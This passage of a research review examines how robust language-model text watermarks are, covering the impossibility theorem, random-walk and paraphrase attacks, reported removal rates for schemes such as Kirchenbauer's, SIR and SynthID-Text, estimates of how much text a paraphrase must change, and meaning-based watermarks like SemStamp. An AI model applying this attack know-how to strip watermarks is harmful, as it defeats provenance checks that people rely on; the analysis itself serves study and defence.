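where $\pi_{\min}$ is the long-run probability of the least likely answer, $\varepsilon_{\text{dist}}$ is the distance from the long-run distribution that the attacker accepts, and $g$ is a number that approaches 1 when the walk tends to get stuck. The sheer number of good answers matters little, because it enters through a logarithm. For $2^{200}$ equally likely answers, the logarithm is only about 140. Getting stuck matters a great deal. If the good answers form two equal groups and each step crosses between them with probability one in a billion, the walk needs around a billion steps to forget where it started.

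Groups like these are plausible. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a story, to which *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good answers. Changing one into the other in small steps always produces muddled mixtures that a strict judge would reject. Zhang and colleagues reply that a watermark also needs a large set of good answers, so the assumption should hold wherever watermarking is possible. This doesn't settle the matter, because the model writes each answer from scratch, so a watermark doesn't need small edits to connect the good answers.

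To test mixing, Harel-Canada and colleagues took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them in a random walk of up to 1,000 steps, and asked a language model which of the two the result came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed. Llama-3.1-70B was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models identified the source in the rest. So the walks didn't mix within the number of steps tested.

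A walk can remove a watermark long before it mixes, though. Someone could recognise a reworded essay as a version of the original even when none of the signal is left. Mixing guarantees success against every possible watermark, but an attacker usually faces one particular watermark. The removal rates therefore matter more than the mixing test. Harel-Canada and colleagues tried seven kinds of change on Kirchenbauer's scheme and on two schemes that take the meaning of the preceding text into account, SIR and Adaptive. This table shows the kind of change that worked best against each, after volunteers had checked the quality:

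| Watermark | Best kind of change | Watermark removed | Removed with quality intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer's | Six tokens at a time | 32% | 23% |
| Adaptive | The whole document at once | 45% | 18% |
| SIR | One sentence at a time | 75% | 49% |

Their headline figures of 26% and 10% are lower because they average over all seven kinds, while an attacker would pick the one that works. The volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts per combination, so the figures in the last column are rough.

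### An attacker who could write the text unaided

The theorem and these tests assume that the attacker is much weaker than the watermarked model. Without that condition the result would be trivial, since a strong attacker can ignore the watermarked answer and write a fresh one. Christ and colleagues make the same point. The theorem therefore matters for attackers who can recognise and polish a good answer but can't produce one.

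Attackers who rewrite the text are probably common, because rewording a correct argument is easier than finding one. A student with a small unwatermarked model may need a stronger, watermarked model to solve a problem, but can then use the small one to reword the solution. If the small model could solve the problem too, the student would have no reason to use the watermarked one.

Zhang and colleagues expect attackers to gain a further advantage as models improve. In their thought experiment, a prompt has $N$ good answers, and the user adds a condition, based on a hash function, that only about one of them satisfies. A model that can comply has about one answer to choose from, so it can't embed a watermark. If the hash behaves randomly, the model would have to try about $N$ answers to find it, which is infeasible for $N = 2^{200}$. The argument therefore works only if the hash is simple enough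 for the model to satisfy the condition without this search, and if the model can still write well under that constraint.

### How far paraphrasing lowers detection

Most attackers would ask for one paraphrase instead of running a long walk, and would want to keep the meaning. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested its own green-list scheme and several rivals on 500 watermarked answers from a small Qwen model, at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. When 30% of the nouns, verbs and similar words were replaced with synonyms, most schemes still detected more than 85% of the longer texts. After a paraphrase by GPT-3.5 Turbo or the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, every version of the VOW scheme detected less than 10%, and no rival remained reliable. The paraphrasing models were stronger than the one that wrote the text, so the test does not show what an attacker with a weaker model could do.

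*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark for models that route each token through a few of many sub-networks. Paraphrasing cut its detection rate to 35% on one model and 57% on another. The paraphrases mostly kept the original meaning. On a similarity scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones score 1, a paraphrase scored 0.63 against its original, while two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13.

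Moderate paraphrasing also cut detection of SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark, from 99.8% to 49.8% in WaterPark, a 2025 comparison of ten watermarks by Liang and colleagues. A single pass through ChatGPT cut detection of all ten to below 30%. These figures come from the summary of WaterPark in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026).

Their own experiment has more dramatic results but is weaker evidence. Among paraphrases of texts that the detector had flagged, 58 of 59 escaped an open-source version of SynthID-Text, and all 141 escaped Kirchenbauer's scheme and the fixed green list. But the SynthID detector had flagged only six of 30 untouched texts, so the 59 paraphrases come from at most six originals. A detector that misses 80% of unaltered output is a poor test of how well a properly configured one would withstand paraphrasing. The open-source version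 also isn't Google's production system.

### How much of the text a rewrite changes

None of these papers reports the share of tokens that changed, but the detection figures allow an estimate. On ordinary answers of about 300 tokens, the scheme of Luan and colleagues detects over 99% at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. If scores vary by about one standard deviation between texts, the average score must be at least 6.6. After paraphrasing, a detection rate below 10% at a 1% false positive rate implies an average of at most about 1, so no more than 16% of the signal survives.

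In this scheme the colour of a token depends on the token and the two before it, so it survives only if all three do. If the changes fall at random and affect a share $s$ of the tokens, then

$$(1-s)^3 \le 0.16, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \ge 46\%.$$

Evenly spaced changes damage the watermark most, because each one then breaks three different groups of tokens. Even with that spacing, the paraphrase must have changed at least 28% of the tokens.

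A similar calculation applies to the walk of Zhang and colleagues against the fixed green list. If half the vocabulary is green, a score of 8.2 on 200 tokens means 158 green tokens, and a score of 1.5 means 110. Removing 48 green tokens takes at least 48 substitutions, or 24% of the text, even if every one replaces a green token with a red one. The walk made its changes without access to the list, so it would have had to replace about 82% of the tokens to lower the score that far.

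The proofs guarantee detection only after much smaller changes than these. The bound for the fixed list covers changes to about 5% of a 200-token text, and the edit-robust code of Christ and colleagues tolerates one edit in 400 bits, or far fewer when the text has realistic entropy. Only the codes for substitutions come close. If a paraphrase replaced 46% of the tokens with others whose labels are unrelated, it would flip only 23% of the bits, and a zero-bit code can tolerate nearly half. But a paraphrase also adds, drops and moves words, and errors in embedding the watermark have usually used up the code's tolerance already.

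These estimates also cast doubt on the usual ways of simulating paraphrases. *Temperature Matters* (2025) masks 30% of the tokens and has a model fill them in, which is milder than the rewrites Luan and colleagues tested.

Longer texts might help the provider, since a detection score grows with the square root of the length. If 16% of the signal survived, a text of about 6,000 tokens would have an average score high enough for reliable detection at the 1% level. The text may need to be longer, because 16% is the most that could have survived. *SemTrace* (2026) cites studies that found some watermark evidence after moderate rewriting when the detector had enough text.

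### Watermarks on meaning

A paraphrase changes many tokens but little of the text's meaning, so a heavy rewrite might amount to only a few substitutions for a watermark attached to meaning. SemStamp, the best-known scheme of this kind, represents the meaning of each sentence as an *embedding*, a point in a high-dimensional space, and uses a key to mark some regions of that space as valid. The model rewrites each sentence until its embedding falls in a valid region. The detector counts valid sentences the way a green-list detector counts green tokens.

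Suppose a quarter of the regions are valid, so the model needs four attempts per sentence on average, and a watermarked text has ten sentences, all valid. An unrelated text of the same length has a 0.35% chance of containing at least seven valid sentences and a 2% chance of containing at least six, so a detector with a false positive rate of at most 1% must require seven. To evade it, an attacker has to move at least four sentences out of the valid regions, whatever they know or can compute. If a paraphrase sends each sentence to a random region with probability 20%, the detector still finds the watermark 95% of the time, but this falls to 27% if the probability is 60%.

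The guarantee for up to three displaced sentences follows from counting alone. But robustness to paraphrasing depends on how often a paraphrase displaces a sentence, and no one has proved a limit on that. A proof would need a formal definition of a change that preserves meaning. Luan and colleagues point out that there is no agreed definition, so they treat robustness as an empirical question. A proof would also need a guarantee that the embedding model places every such rewording near the original. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) concedes that a strong paraphraser could move a text into another region and evade its watermark.

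The evidence for such schemes comes mostly from experiments. *SemField* (2026), for example, tests its detector on text rewritten at two levels and on text changed in other ways. Cohen and colleagues offer a framework in which a proof could at least be stated. They define a watermark as robust if the detector finds it in any text that approximates enough blocks of the model's output. "Approximates" can mean any relation that a computer can check efficiently, so a designer could choose closeness in meaning. But the framework only extends robustness from a simpler watermark to one that holds more information, so someone would first have to build a simple watermark that provably survives rewording.

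Rewriting a whole text causes a further problem because it splits, merges and reorders sentences. *AliMark* (2026) therefore tests paraphrasers that work sentence by sentence separately from those that restructure the text. If the valid regions for a sentence depend on the sentences before it, merging two sentences also changes the valid regions for later ones. *PMark* (2025) reports over 75% detection at a 1% false positive rate after GPT-3.5 paraphrased whole paragraphs. This is well above the token-level results, but GPT-3.5 is an old paraphraser, and *PMark* leaves the rigorous analysis of its context-dependent seeds to future work.

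Other schemes use meaning to choose which tokens to favour. *SimKey* (Kodama, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) derives the watermark key from the meaning of the preceding text, so a paraphrase should produce the same key. Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, combine the embeddings of the context and the candidate token, and report particular strength against translation. Both papers base their robustness claims on experiments. The results of Harel-Canada and colleagues are a reason for caution, because SIR, which also uses the meaning of the context, was the easiest to remove of the three watermarks they tested.

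Basing a watermark on meaning does not by itself make it robust. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) tests a watermark that pushes a model's internal activations in a secret direction that corresponds to some meaning. Random directions worked as well as meaningful ones, which suggests that the detector detected the disturbance itself. At equal fluency, the watermark was never easier to detect than Kirchenbauer's.

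A watermark also has less room to vary a text's meaning than its wording. In a translation, the source text determines what each sentence must mean, and *Semantic Differentiation* finds that SemStamp performs poorly on such tasks even before any attack.

The impossibility theorem also covers watermarks on meaning, because its attacker may change the meaning as long as the quality doesn't drop. For these watermarks, the doubts about mixing help the provider. In tests by Harel-Canada and colleagues, every text was still recognisable as a version of its original after hundreds of small changes, so a good deal of the meaning must have survived. But their judges could compare each text with its original, which a detector can do only if the provider stores every answer.
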